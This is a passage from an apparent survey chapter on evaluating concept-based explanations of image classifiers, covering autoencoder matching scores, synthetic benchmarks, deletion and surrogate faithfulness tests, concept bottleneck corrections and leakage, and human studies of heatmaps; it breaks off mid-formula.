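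An autoencoder's directions have no names, so Klotz and colleagues first matched them to people's labels on ordinary photographs. For each attribute they chose up to three directions, starting with the one whose activity best fitted the labels and then adding others that covered the cases it missed. Using more than one direction allows for cases where the autoencoder splits an attribute such as "striped belly" between a direction for stripes and another for bellies.

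They then checked whether the matched directions responded to the edits. A group counts as active if any of its directions is active. If $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is the average change in activity for the attribute that the edit added, and $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ the change for the one it removed, then

$$\text{TAPAScore} = \Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}}$$

Suppose the "spotted" group is active in 20 of 100 pictures before the edit and 60 after, while the "solid" group drops from 70 to 40. The changes are 0.4 and −0.3, so the score is 0.7. A perfect score is 2, or 1 for synCOCO, where the edits only remove things.

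The score passed the kind of random control described earlier, falling to nearly zero for an untrained autoencoder and for random activations. The match to people's labels also got clearly worse. Some established measures did much worse on this control. One meant to show whether each direction has a single meaning hardly changed, and another, which measures how well the autoencoder preserves similarities between pictures, was higher for the untrained autoencoder than for trained ones.

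Klotz and colleagues tried dictionaries of 128 to 4,096 directions. On birds, larger TopK autoencoders matched people's labels better, up to 2,048 directions, but their response to edits peaked at a smaller size and then fell sharply. This is possible because a direction can match a label without detecting the attribute. For example, a direction might respond to cardinals as a species. It would fit the label "red crown" fairly well on ordinary photographs, but it would stay active if someone painted the crown blue, because the bird would still be recognisable as a cardinal. A larger dictionary has room for more such specialised directions, which gives the matching step more candidates. Klotz and colleagues subtract the match that an untrained autoencoder would achieve, which corrects for chance matches but not for directions that respond to something correlated with the attribute.

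The pattern varied between designs. On birds, response scores closely followed matching scores in two of the other three designs, and the third showed no sharp decline. On everyday scenes, most designs had worse response scores at the largest dictionary sizes, even though their matching scores improved or levelled off. Klotz and colleagues recommend dictionaries of moderate size. This is reasonable for similar data, but the best size probably depends on how many concepts the pictures contain.

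They acknowledge that the method can only be as good as the labels. Their autoencoders took as input the outputs of CLIP and DINOv2, a general-purpose image network. The scores therefore show whether a direction tracks an attribute, but not whether any classifier uses it.

### Data with a known rule

Bad labels are a general problem in research on bottlenecks. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, reviewed 123 papers published since 2020 and found that 72 used CUB. They describe its labels as noisy, incomplete and partly subjective, and see no clear practical purpose in correcting a bird's attributes. When a bottleneck fails on such data, it is hard to tell whether the model or the dataset caused the failure.

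Researchers can instead generate the data from a known rule. In one benchmark, a model sorts fictional robots into "Glorps" and "Drents" using nine body parts, such as the shape of the head or feet. The researchers decide which parts matter, and they can make labels wrong or leave out a relevant concept. They can also lower the resolution until a machine can detect a feature that people can't see, so nobody could correct the model's score for that feature.

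The other benchmark asks whether a completed Sudoku board is valid. It has 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block, and the board is valid only if all 27 are correct. If a model makes independent errors at a rate $\epsilon$ for each concept, it rejects a valid board with probability

$$1 - (1 - \epsilon)^{27}$$

With an error rate of 1%, this is 24%. Many decisions can therefore be wrong even when average concept accuracy is high, if the rule requires every concept to be right.

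Researchers who know the rule that generated the labels may still not know which rule a network learned, because when two body parts always occur together, the network can use either. The benchmarks can separate such parts and let researchers compare each concept score with the truth. *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) scores bottlenecks on several properties, including whether a concept score responds to the right part of the picture, whether it is free of other concepts and how much information leaks through it. It reports trade-offs between these properties that a single accuracy figure would hide.

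### How closely planted cues resemble natural ones

Some natural cues resemble the planted ones. Hospital tags appear on real X-rays, and photographs of skin lesions sometimes include coloured calibration patches, which are more common with benign lesions. *S²COPE* (2026) describes a method that found concepts such as "orange circular marker" and "green circular patch" in 29,967 skin-lesion photographs without prior information about the patches. This is better than the results for ACE would suggest, but the patches are bright, compact and easy to name, and a person still has to recognise that they are medically irrelevant.

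Other natural cues resemble the blur. Adebayo and colleagues mention a network that was supposed to detect hip fractures but relied on the type of scanner. A scanner may affect the whole image slightly, so there is no single region to highlight and no obvious word for what has changed. Natural cues also tend to predict the label less reliably than planted ones, and they may be hard to separate from features that a network should use.

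*Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues, 2026) tests one method on both kinds, which is rare. The method factorises a network's activations into concepts. Then, for each mistake the network makes, it moves the activation slightly in the direction that would correct the answer. If the network missed a waterbird photographed on land, this step tends to add a "water background" concept, which suggests that the network was relying on the background. The method needs class labels, but not a list of suspected cues.

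In Waterbirds, a dataset made by pasting birds onto land or water backgrounds, the concepts flagged by the method had an average correlation of 0.39 with the background, compared with 0.15 for other pairs of concepts and cues. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the task was to recognise blond hair and the cue was gender. The corresponding correlations were only 0.16 and 0.12. Vitry and colleagues suggest that their factorisation does not easily capture something as abstract as gender. Another possibility is that the network used narrower cues that only partly coincide with gender, which would make the label "gender" an imperfect ground truth.

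Success with one planted cue may not predict success with another. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, compared published results for methods meant to stop networks from relying on spurious cues. The best method on Waterbirds was the second worst on NICO++, another image benchmark. They argue that benchmarks differ in how strongly the cue predicts the label, how easy the cue is to learn and how hard the intended task is, and that users should choose the benchmark most similar to their own problem. The study concerned methods for training networks, but its advice seems sensible for explanation methods too. If a method finds a hospital tag, we know it can find small, visible marks, but a radiologist worried about differences between scanners would need a test with a cue spread across the whole image.

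## Tests that change or rebuild the network's computation

Most users have a finished network and cannot plant a cue in its training data, but they can still test an explanation by intervening in the network's computation. They can remove whatever the explanation ranks highest and see how far the output falls, or try to rebuild the output from the explanation alone. With a concept bottleneck model, they can also overwrite a concept score and see whether the predicted class changes as it should.

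### Deleting concepts

A deletion test removes concepts in order of importance. If an explanation ranks "red crest" first for a cardinal, removing the crest should lower the cardinal logit more than removing any other concept. The faster the output falls, the better the explanation scores.

To test their methods, developers have deleted concepts in many ways. For ACE, they painted a concept's pixels grey. For MCD, they filled the pixels in with plausible surroundings, and for HU-MCD, they masked them. For CRAFT, they set the amount of the concept to zero and rebuilt the activation. Kumar and Ahuja (2025) compared these choices in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* and found that almost every new method came with its own test, and that nobody had checked the tests against one another.

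Kumar and Ahuja object that researchers don't know how to delete one concept without disturbing others, and that the altered input may be unlike anything the network has processed before. For example, suppose the direction for "crest" is $(1, 0)$ and the direction for "red" is $(0.8, 0.6)$. A bird with a grey crest has the activation $(5, 0)$, which is five units of crest. One way to delete "red" is to subtract the part of the activation that lies along its direction, $4 \times (0.8, 0.6) = (3.2, 2.4)$. This leaves $(1.8, -2.4)$, so deleting "red" has removed almost two thirds of the crest component, even though the bird was never red. If the layer ends in a ReLU, no photograph could produce the negative number, so the network's output for this activation may reveal little about how it classifies real birds.

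CRAFT avoids negative amounts, but setting an amount to zero may still not correspond to a bird without a crest. Painting the crest grey has a similar problem because it leaves a crest-shaped grey patch. People can also exploit unrealistic inputs. Kumar and Ahuja cite work in which researchers changed a model's behavior only on such inputs, which hid its dependence on features it should not have used.

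They conclude that deletion tests are unreliable and avoid them. This goes a little too far. A deletion shows what the network computes for the altered input, and comparing two rankings of the same concepts under the same deletions is fairer than comparing results from different tests. But the test checks only the ranking. An explanation that gives the crest 90% of the credit and the mask 10% gets the same result as one that gives them 51% and 49%.

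### Rebuilding the output from the explanation

Kumar and Ahuja's own test, SURF (short for "surrogate faithfulness"), does check the sizes of the scores. It treats the explanation as a formula and compares the result with the network's real output. If $s_{i,k}(a)$ is the amount of class $i$'s concept $k$ in the activation $a$, and $\alpha_{i,k}$ is that concept's importance score, the surrogate's logit is

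$$\hat z_i = \sum_k \alpha_{i,k}\, s_{i,k}(a)$$

plus the network's own constant for the class, where there is one. Nothing in this formula needs training. Kumar and Ahuja chose a simple sum because it resembles the mental arithmetic of a reader who sees a list of concepts with a score beside each.

They measure two errors over all $C$ classes and average them over the test pictures:

$$\text{logit error} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_i |z_i - \hat z_i|, \qquad \text{probability error} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - \hat p_i|$$

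The probability error is the share of probability that the surrogate puts on the wrong classes, from 0 (perfect) to 1. The following example has three classes.

| Class | Network's logit | Surrogate's logit | Network's probability | Surrogate's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardinal | 3 | 1 | 84% | 51% |
| Tanager | 1 | 0.5 | 11% | 31% |
| Sparrow | 0 | 0 | 4% | 19% |

The surrogate gets the top class right, but its logit error is 0.83 and its probability error is 0.34. A test of only the top class would not detect these errors.

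Kumar and Ahuja checked SURF on explanations whose quality they knew. The perfect explanation, which used the final layer's own weights as concept directions and importances, had a logit error and a probability error of zero. With the right directions but random importances, the errors were 2.70 and 0.862, and with random directions as well, they were 3.17 and 0.883. Older tests did worse on this check. ICE's test doesn't use the importances, so it gave a perfect score to the explanation with random importances. The test for ConceptSHAP, another discovery method, trains a surrogate with about a million parameters. The surrogate matched the network's top class for 9% of pictures when the explanation was perfect and for 98% when it was random. A flexible surrogate can evidently learn the classification for itself, much as a final layer can learn to classify from random scores.

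SURF's surrogate still matched the top class 97.5% of the time with random importances, so agreement on the top class is very weak evidence that importance scores are right. The probability error is also nearly the same for random importances as for a completely random explanation. This is probably because random importances between 0 and 1 shrink the logits, and small logits spread the probability almost evenly over all the classes.

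Kumar and Ahuja then compared seven discovery methods on a network trained to recognise the 101 kinds of object in Caltech-101. One of these, CDISCO, finds its directions by singular value decomposition.

| Method | Logit error | Probability error | Same top class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 1.04 | 0.195 | 99.2% |
| HU-MCD | 1.97 | 0.384 | 99.7% |
| MCD | 2.60 | 0.426 | 99.4% |
| ICE | 3.33 | 0.628 | 98.9% |
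| CRAFT | 3.19 | 0.878 | 90.6% |
| ConceptSHAP | 3.28 | 0.882 | 6.3% |
| CDISCO | 3.40 | 0.932 | 0.2% |

CRAFT's probability error is about the same as that of a random explanation, although its surrogate usually picks the right class. This is partly because CRAFT's importance score is an unsigned share of variance, which its developers didn't design as a multiplier. Rescaling the scores might bring the probabilities closer to the network's, but it would not correct the order of the classes, and the correlation between the surrogate's ranking and the network's was only 0.07. The result is a fair warning against multiplying and adding CRAFT's scores, but it doesn't show that CRAFT finds the wrong concepts.

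Kumar and Ahuja suggest that most of the methods do badly because they discover each class's concepts only from pictures of that class. Concepts learned from tanagers may describe a cardinal's activation poorly and so distort the surrogate's tanager logit. They also left out MCD's extra subspace, which captures whatever the concepts miss, because users can't interpret it. Without it, MCD no longer splits the logit exactly.

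The sparse autoencoder also had the lowest probability error in two other object-recognition networks, at 0.226 and 0.567, but MCD did better on facial attributes. In a network that estimates people's ages, the autoencoder's surrogate differed from the network's estimate by an average of 3.7 years, while the network's estimates were wrong by an average of 5.1 years. As the number of concepts increased, MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily before levelling off, while CRAFT, ICE, ConceptSHAP and CDISCO improved only slightly or got worse on at least one of the two errors.

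These results are limited because each method had only five concepts per class, and the autoencoder had 505 directions in total with five active at a time, which is tiny for an autoencoder. SURF also applies only to the final layer, where the logit is already a weighted sum. At that layer, an explanation with one direction per class that copies the class's weights always has zero error, but a reader would learn from it only that the bird looks like a cardinal. Kumar and Ahuja therefore recommend reporting SURF with a test of whether people can understand the concepts.

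### A network whose concepts add up

Another approach is to build the network so that its logits are sums of concept contributions. Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FaCT*, did this with B-cos layers, which replace the usual weighted sum and ReLU. If $\hat w$ is a list of weights scaled to length 1, a B-cos unit computes

$$(\hat w \cdot x)\,|\cos(\hat w, x)|^{B-1}$$

where the cosine measures how closely the input $x$ lines up with the weights and $B$ is a fixed number that controls how strongly alignment counts. For any one input, the whole layer then acts like a table of weights $\tilde W(x)$ multiplied by that input. So does a stack of such layers.

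In the middle of this network, Parchami-Araghi and colleagues placed a sparse autoencoder with no constants in its encoder. The later layers receive only the autoencoder's reconstruction, so everything that reaches the logit has to pass through the concepts. If $u_k$ is the activity of concept $k$, the logit for class $c$ is

$$z_c = \sum_k \tilde W_{c,k}(u)\, u_k$$

with a further sum over the positions in the picture. This holds at any layer, whereas SURF is limited to the last one. The same arithmetic run backwards traces each concept's activity to the pixels. The largest loss of ImageNet accuracy, compared with the same B-cos network without concepts, was under 3%.

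The classes share concepts, which helps explain mistakes. When the network classified a basketball picture as volleyball, four concepts contributed to the logits for both classes: a ball, jerseys, a person in a shirt and limbs. A heatmap of the same picture did not show why the network confused the two sports.

Even when the contributions sum exactly to the logit, removing a concept can change the logit by a different amount than its contribution, because the weights $\tilde W(u)$ depend on the concepts too. For example, suppose a single unit has $B = 2$ and weights $(0.6, 0.8)$, and a bird's crest and mask concepts have values 3 and 4. The input points in the same direction as the weights, so the output is $1.8 + 3.2 = 5$. Removing the crest leaves $(0, 4)$, whose cosine with the weights is 0.8, and the output drops to $3.2 \times 0.8 = 2.56$. This is a drop of 2.44, although the crest's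 contribution was only 1.8. The contributions are correct for the original input, but finding the output without the crest requires running the network again.

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues reran the network in a deletion test. Removing concepts in order of contribution lowered the logit and the accuracy faster than removing them in the order given by gradients or Sobol indices. The usual objections to deletion tests are weaker here, because this network always runs with most of its concepts at zero. But a few concepts in one middle layer contributed to every decision, and removing those alone sharply reduced accuracy. Ordering by contribution still worked best when the researchers exempted these concepts from deletion.

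FaCT has the strongest claim to faithfulness of the methods in this section, but it requires a special architecture, so it can't explain an ordinary network already in use. The weights also differ from picture to picture and the vocabulary has at least 8,192 concepts, so a reader can't learn one fixed rule for cardinals from FaCT.

### Correcting a bottleneck's concepts

Correcting a bottleneck's concept scores is a more direct intervention. Researchers usually simulate this by replacing the predicted scores with concept labels, and they report how much accuracy rises.

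A rise in accuracy after the correction shows that the final part of the model, which predicts the class from the concepts, uses the concept in roughly the right way. It doesn't show that the model's own score, computed from the photograph, measured the concept, because the correction replaces that score. Suppose a model's "crest" score actually tracks thick bills. Setting it to "present" for a cardinal may well improve the prediction anyway, provided that the final part gives that score a positive weight for cardinals.

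Corrections that make predictions worse are more revealing. Skirzyński and colleagues corrected models on their robot benchmark, where they knew every true concept. An ordinary network reached 88% accuracy. The table gives the results for standard bottlenecks with five sets of concepts.

| Source of the concepts and labels | No corrections | All concepts corrected |
|---|---|---|
| The rule that generated the labels | 84.5% | 92.0% |
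| Concepts people would list from a sample | 77.6% | 85.7% |
| The same list, labelled by CLIP | 71.9% | 53.6% |
| List written by a language model | 72.7% | 64.1% |
| Single words ranked by CLIP | 74.2% | 68.4% |

Giving the last three models the true concept values lowered their accuracy. To find out why, Skirzyński and colleagues replaced each model's concept scores with the same scores rounded to yes or no. This changed none of the model's yes-or-no answers, but accuracy fell by a similar amount. The models had been relying on the exact scores, and any correction removed that information. Rounding also removes legitimate uncertainty, since a 55% chance of a crest and a 99% chance both become "yes", so some of the loss may not be leakage. But with the concepts in the first two rows, true values helped more than rounded ones, which suggests that rounding alone doesn't explain the loss.

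The benefit also depends on which concepts the user gets right. A simulated expert and a language model each answered about 80% of the robot questions correctly, but the expert's answers recovered 42% of the possible gain in accuracy and the language model's only 11%. The language model's answers helped less because its mistakes were concentrated on whether the robot had knees, the concept that most often needed correcting.

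In an ordinary concept bottleneck, correcting one concept's score leaves the others unchanged. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, 2026) describes a model in which one correction also updates the other scores. The model assigns each photograph a probability of belonging to each of several "latent classes", which are typical combinations of concepts. Suppose a photograph has a 40% chance of belonging to a class in which 90% of birds have crests and 80% have masks. It has a 60% chance of belonging to a class in which 10% have crests and 20% have masks. The probability of a mask is then 44%. If the user confirms a crest, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the first class to 86%, which raises the probability of a mask to 71%.

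On CUB, five corrections raised this model's accuracy from 72% to 97%. The best competing model reached 88%, and a standard bottleneck with yes-or-no concepts reached 77%. These figures probably overstate what a birdwatcher could achieve, because the simulated corrections come from CUB's species-wide labels and so give a clue to the species even when the feature isn't visible in the photo.

### Measuring leakage

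Researchers began to suspect bottlenecks of leakage soon after they appeared. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) traces the evidence to two papers from 2021. Margeloiu and colleagues used heatmaps to argue that an accurate concept score may rely on features unrelated to the concept. Mahinpei and colleagues showed that continuous scores let the final part of a model use information about other concepts or the class. The second result is firmer because heatmaps are questionable evidence.

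In 2025 Parisini and colleagues proposed a way to measure the amount of leakage. Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, give formulas for two kinds. If $t_i$ is the true label for concept $i$, $s_i$ the model's score and $Y$ the class, then

$$\text{task leakage}_i = \frac{\mathrm{ReLU}\big(I(s_i; Y) - I(t_i; Y)\big)}{H(Y)}$$

$$\text{inter-concept leakage}_{ij} = \frac{\mathrm{ReLU}\big(I(s_i; s_j) - I(t_i; t_j)\big)}{\sqrt{H(s_i)\,H(s_j)}}$$

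Here $I$ is mutual information, as before, and $H$ is entropy, the amount of uncertainty in a quantity. Task leakage is positive if a concept's score contains more information about the class than the concept's true label does. Inter-concept leakage is positive if two concepts' scores share more information with each other than their true labels do.

A classifier might distinguish four equally common species: cardinals (crest, thick bill), waxwings (crest, thin bill), finches (no crest, thick bill) and warblers (no crest, thin bill). As in an earlier example, the crest score is 4 for crested birds with thick bills, 2 for crested birds with thin bills and −3 for the rest. The true crest label gives one bit of information about the species, and the score gives 1.5 bits. The entropy of the species is two bits, so the extra half bit makes task leakage 0.25. The crest and bill labels are unrelated,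 but the crest score gives half a bit of information about an accurate bill score, which makes inter-concept leakage 0.41.

Both formulas compare amounts of information, not its content. If the "crest" score depended only on bills, it would still give one bit about the species, and its task leakage would be zero. Inter-concept leakage would reveal the error only if bills were also on the concept list. Interpreting these measures therefore also requires knowing the accuracy of each concept. In this example, the "crest" score would be no more accurate than guessing.

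Moreau and colleagues applied the measures to a bottleneck model that classifies news articles from their text and pictures. It was 98.1% accurate, against 98.5% for a similar model without a bottleneck. Concepts that the model detected poorly leaked more information about the class, and concepts that leaked about the class also tended to leak about each other. The researchers then added an estimate of task leakage to the training objective and replaced the final weighted sum with a more flexible function of each concept. They report that these changes gave the best balance of accuracy, concept detection and leakage among the models they compared. But training a model to lower a leakage measure may not remove the leakage itself, so testing the model with corrected concepts would provide useful independent evidence.

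Park's model passes only yes-or-no concept values to its final part, so graded values can't carry extra information, and Park reports no leakage. This is plausible, but yes-or-no values don't guarantee it. With 112 of them, training could in principle set a few unimportant concepts wrongly in a pattern that identifies the species.

### The case for leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage, which all these designs treat as a fault, is necessary because real concept lists are nearly always incomplete. For example, a classifier can't reliably identify reptiles from a list of animal features that leaves out scales. If the photograph $X$ contains substantial information about the class $Y$ that the concepts $C$ lack ($I(Y; X \mid C)$ is well above zero), a bottleneck restricted to pure concept information has to be less accurate than it could be.

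Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage "benign" if it meets two conditions. The model's representation must split into a part that corrections overwrite and a remainder $R$, and the remainder must supply what the concepts lack:

$$I(Y; R \mid C) \approx I(Y; X \mid C)$$

A user's correction must also overwrite all the information about each concept that matters for the class. Otherwise the model could keep using a copy of the old value.

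To encourage this, training adds a penalty for predicting the wrong class when every concept is set to its true value. Espinosa Zarlenga proved that minimising this penalty achieves the first condition, assuming that corrections overwrite only the concept information and that the final part of the network is flexible enough. There is no such proof for the second condition. The argument for it is that networks tend to learn simple solutions, and using the value the user supplies is simpler than encoding the concept again elsewhere. In support, an ordinary network trained with the penalty, but with no other concept training, began to respond to corrections, and the units that the corrections overwrote came to track their concepts moderately well.

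The main experiment used CUB with only 22 of its 112 concepts. It compared an independently trained bottleneck with a hybrid trained with the penalty. The hybrid has 500 extra units that can carry any information.

| | Independent bottleneck | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| Species accuracy | 47.6% | 73.3% |
| Concept detection (50% is guessing) | 93.9% | 93.7% |

The hybrid also did better when users corrected it. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five units with the largest weights in each model. The two models shared 4.3 of these units on average, nearly as many as the 4.5 shared by two independent bottlenecks trained from different random starts. Without the penalty, the two models shared 2.0. Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that the leaky model uses concepts much as the other does, and that complaints about lost interpretability cannot be disproved unless critics define interpretability.

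The argument refutes the claim that leakage always ruins corrections. It is also reasonable to prefer a partial explanation of an accurate model to a complete explanation of a model that is wrong more than half the time. The argument about weights is less convincing, because 500 small weights can easily add up to more than five large ones. The gap in accuracy means the two models disagree on at least a quarter of the photographs, and the free units are the obvious reason.

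Espinosa Zarlenga also says that an incomplete concept list prevents even a bottleneck without leakage from fully explaining its predictions. This seems wrong, because such a model computes its answer from the 22 scores alone. The scores therefore explain the answer completely, even when it is mistaken, though they can't explain the bird's true species. The claim "less interpretable" is also falsifiable, since one could test whether people who see the concept scores predict the independent bottleneck's answers better than the hybrid's.

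Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leaked information may include spurious cues, but sets this aside as a general problem of neural networks. For an auditor it is a central problem, because a bottleneck is supposed to make such cues visible. It therefore matters where the extra information is. Software can report the total contribution of the hybrid's free units as "other evidence", so a user can see when it decides the case, but the user can't see when information hidden inside a score named "crest" does the same.

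The robot benchmark gives mixed evidence on how much leakage helps. One concept list lacked some foot shapes that appeared only in the test data, and the extra information that a concept embedding model can carry only partly made up for the missing concept. That model was 86% accurate before corrections, against 78% for the standard bottleneck, but its lead shrank to two points after all corrections, and it never did better than the ordinary network.

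### Changing the concept in the input

Overwriting a score tests only the layers that come after it. To find out whether the whole network responds to a concept, researchers have to change the concept in the input, for example by painting out a crest. Goyal and colleagues (2019) defined the result as the causal concept effect in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect*:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(x) \mid do(C = 1)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[f(x) \mid do(C = 0)\big]$$

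The symbol $do$ means changing the concept while leaving the rest of the picture alone, rather than selecting photographs that happen to contain it. Suppose a network's score for "cardinal" is 0.2 if the bird has a crest plus 0.6 if there is snow, and that 90% of crested birds but only 10% of others appear in snow. The average score is 0.74 for photographs with crests and 0.06 for those without, a difference of 0.68, but the causal effect of the crest is only 0.2. A method that compares the two groups of photographs would also attribute to the crest the 0.48 that comes from snow.

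Changing a concept in a picture can be difficult. When Goyal and colleagues couldn't edit a picture directly, they used a generative model to produce versions with and without the concept, but such a model may also alter other things. Text is easier to change because people can rewrite it. CEBaB, a dataset that Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues released in 2022, contains restaurant reviews that people edited to change one aspect, such as the service, while keeping the others. Researchers can run a classifier on both versions of a review and compare the change in its output with the change that an explanation predicts. Skirzyński and colleagues report that the dataset has 15,089 texts and four concepts, and describe its labels as noisy, incomplete and partly subjective.

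The edited bird pairs in synCUB would allow a similar comparison for images. Running a species classifier on both pictures in each pair would show whether and how much the changed attribute affects its answer.

### Present, used and correctly weighted

Experiments like these can support three findings. Probes and autoencoders provide evidence that a concept is readable from a network's activations. Editing the input can show that the network uses the concept. Only comparing predicted with actual effects tests whether an explanation gives the concept's weight correctly. Each finding can be true without the next.

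The robots are a clear example of a concept that is readable but hardly used. In the concept embedding model, a separate classifier could recover the missing foot shapes from the internal numbers with 99% accuracy. But when Skirzyński and colleagues trained that classifier only on robots with familiar feet, its accuracy on robots with new feet fell to between 30% and 90%. The internal numbers contained the information, but in a form that the final part of the model, which had also learned from familiar feet, could not use well.

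The opposite can happen too. The standard bottleneck had a useful weight for knees, but its knee detector was no better than guessing. When Skirzyński and colleagues constrained that weight to zero, accuracy before corrections rose because the model no longer used a useless score. But corrections then added only one or two percentage points, down from about eight. A developer comparing the two models by uncorrected accuracy would have chosen the constrained one, even though its weight for knees was wrong.

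## Experiments with people, in the laboratory and in use

Tests on a network can show that an explanation is accurate, but to find out whether anyone learns from it, researchers have to give it to people and measure what they do. In these experiments, people may predict the network's output, recognise a concept, judge whether the network is right, or say which explanation they prefer. An explanation that does well on one of these tasks may not do well on another.

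### Predicting a network from heatmaps

In the caption experiment described earlier, people with heatmaps did no better than guessing (52%) when asked which part of a picture a network used. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) asked 64 people with technical backgrounds to predict a network's output for 14 new photographs. The network could report any of 20 kinds of object. In half the tasks, participants predicted whether it would report a cat, and in the other half, whether it would report a horse. For each photograph, they could study 12 similar training pictures with the network's results. The network had correctly found the animal in six of these, missed it in three, and reported it in three where it was absent. Half the participants also saw heatmaps of the 12 pictures, made with relevance propagation,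 but nobody saw a heatmap of the new photograph.

People with heatmaps predicted 60.7% of the results correctly, compared with 55.1% for people without them. Over 14 photographs, that is less than one extra correct answer per person. Participants also overestimated the network, predicting that it would be right 67.3% of the time when it was right for only six of the 14 photographs. Across all groups, they correctly predicted 79.4% of the correct detections but only 46.9% of the false alarms and 36.7% of the misses. The paper's conclusion gives higher figures for the errors, 49.2% and 43.8%, apparently for the people with heatmaps. If so, nearly all of the gain from heatmaps came from better predictions of the network's mistakes.

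The heatmaps had a much larger effect on what people noticed. Participants listed the features they thought the network was sensitive to. With heatmaps, 83.9% of the listed features had a location, such as ears, legs or an outline, compared with 54.6% without. Alqaraawi and colleagues warn that heatmaps may distract people from properties such as contrast and lighting, which can affect the output but can't be highlighted. They also found heatmaps nearly useless for images in which the network had missed an animal, because when it detects little evidence for a horse, for example, there is little to highlight.

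*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) reports a larger experiment with 1,150 people recruited online, of whom 723 passed the checks. In each of three rounds, participants studied five pictures with the network's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new ones. Depending on the group, the study pictures came with a heatmap, no explanation, or a map of visually striking regions that had nothing to do with the network. The new pictures had no map.

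There were three tasks, each with two classes:

- **Huskies and wolves.** The network relied on the background, such as snow or grass. Half of the pictures were ones it got wrong, so knowing the animals didn't help.
- **Leaves.** The network told apart two plant families that people can't distinguish by the leaf's shape.
- **Foxes.** A standard ImageNet network often confused kit foxes with red foxes, and it was wrong about half of the pictures shown.

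The table gives the percentage of correct predictions, averaged over the three rounds. Guessing would give 50%.

| Shown while learning | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 62 | 75 | 60 |
| Map unrelated to the network | 59 | 77 | 56 |
| Gradient | 66 | 85 | 60 |
| SmoothGrad | 74 | 85 | 56 |
| Integrated gradients | 71 | 83 | 59 |
| Grad-CAM | 82 | 83 | 54 |
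| Occlusion | 75 | 83 | 55 |

Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad significantly improved predictions for the huskies and wolves, while the gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients significantly improved them for the leaves. No method helped with the foxes.

Colin and colleagues suggest that heatmaps fail when people need to know what the network detected as well as where. If a heatmap highlights the snow, people can tell that the network ignores the dog, but highlighting a fox's ear helps little if the two species differ in the shape of the ear. The researchers measured how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked, and found that heatmaps were less useful when the regions looked more alike. This fits the case for concepts well, but the evidence is weaker than the strong correlation suggests, because there were only three tasks and they differed in other ways too, including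 the network. Colin and colleagues also didn't test whether adding concepts would have helped with the foxes.

A further comparison found no relationship between usefulness and deletion scores, or perhaps a slightly negative one. A heatmap can therefore locate the pixels that matter to the network well and still not help a person predict what the network will do.

### Telling right answers from wrong ones

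People who use a classifier often want to know whether to believe a particular answer. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested whether explanations help them decide, with 950 people in 19 studies of 50 each. It compared Grad-CAM with three networks that have built-in explanations. BagNet adds up evidence from small regions of a picture, so its heatmap for a class sums to the class score. ProtoPNet, from Rudin's group, compares parts of pictures, and ProtoTree arranges such comparisons in a decision tree.

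In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and said whether they thought the prediction was correct. In another, they saw explanations for four possible bird species and tried to pick the correct species. Kim and colleagues hid the species' names so that participants had to rely on the explanations.

| | Grad-CAM | BagNet | ProtoPNet | ProtoTree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
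| Believed a correct prediction | 72.4% | 75.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| Believed a wrong prediction | 67.2% | 57.6% | 53.6% | 62.8% |
| Picked the right species when the network was right | 71.2% | 45.6% | 54.5% | 33.8% |
| Picked the right species when the network was wrong | 26.4% | 32.0% | not tested | not tested |

People believed most of the wrong predictions, and those using Grad-CAM believed correct predictions hardly more often than wrong ones. When the network was wrong, Grad-CAM users picked the correct species about as often as they would have by guessing (25%).

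Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations create trust even in wrong answers. They may be right, but they had no comparison group without explanations, because people who saw neither an explanation nor a species name would have had nothing to judge. So some of the trust could be a tendency to say yes.

For Grad-CAM and BagNet, participants also tried to identify which of the four species the network had predicted. With BagNet, they only had to choose the heatmap with the most red, and they did so correctly 50.4% of the time when the network was right and 30.0% when it was wrong. BagNet's heatmaps are faithful by construction, but the maps for the most likely species evidently looked too similar for people to compare by eye.

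ProtoPNet and ProtoTree had a different problem, which was that their scores for how much one part of a picture looks like another didn't match people's perceptions. The correlation between ProtoTree's similarity scores and people's ratings was only 0.06, and for ProtoPNet there was no significant relationship. Participants understood decision trees well enough, answering 86.5% of questions about a simple one correctly. The mismatch in similarity is a serious difficulty for Rudin's proposal to use such networks in place of black boxes, because people can easily follow the reasoning "this part looks like that part" but can't use it to check the answer if they see no resemblance.

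*HIVE* may have been unfair to these two networks. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that *HIVE* sorted the prototypes by class and hid their activation values, although many such networks do not reach decisions that way. It also calls detailed ratings of vague qualities unreliable. Kim and colleagues had simplified the explanations after participants in pilot studies found ProtoTree's full version overwhelming. Their results therefore apply to an explanation that a novice can get through in a few minutes, and an expert with the full version might do better.

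### How people read a heatmap

*A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (Yang, Folke and Shafto, 2022) proposes that people start by assuming the network will answer as they would. They then compare its heatmap with the ones they would have drawn to justify each possible answer, and shift their prediction towards the answer whose imagined map is most similar.

Let $P(c \mid x)$ be a person's belief, before seeing any heatmap, that the network assigned picture $x$ to class $c$. Let $s_c$ be the cosine similarity between the heatmap $e$ and the map people would draw for that class. The belief after seeing the heatmap is then

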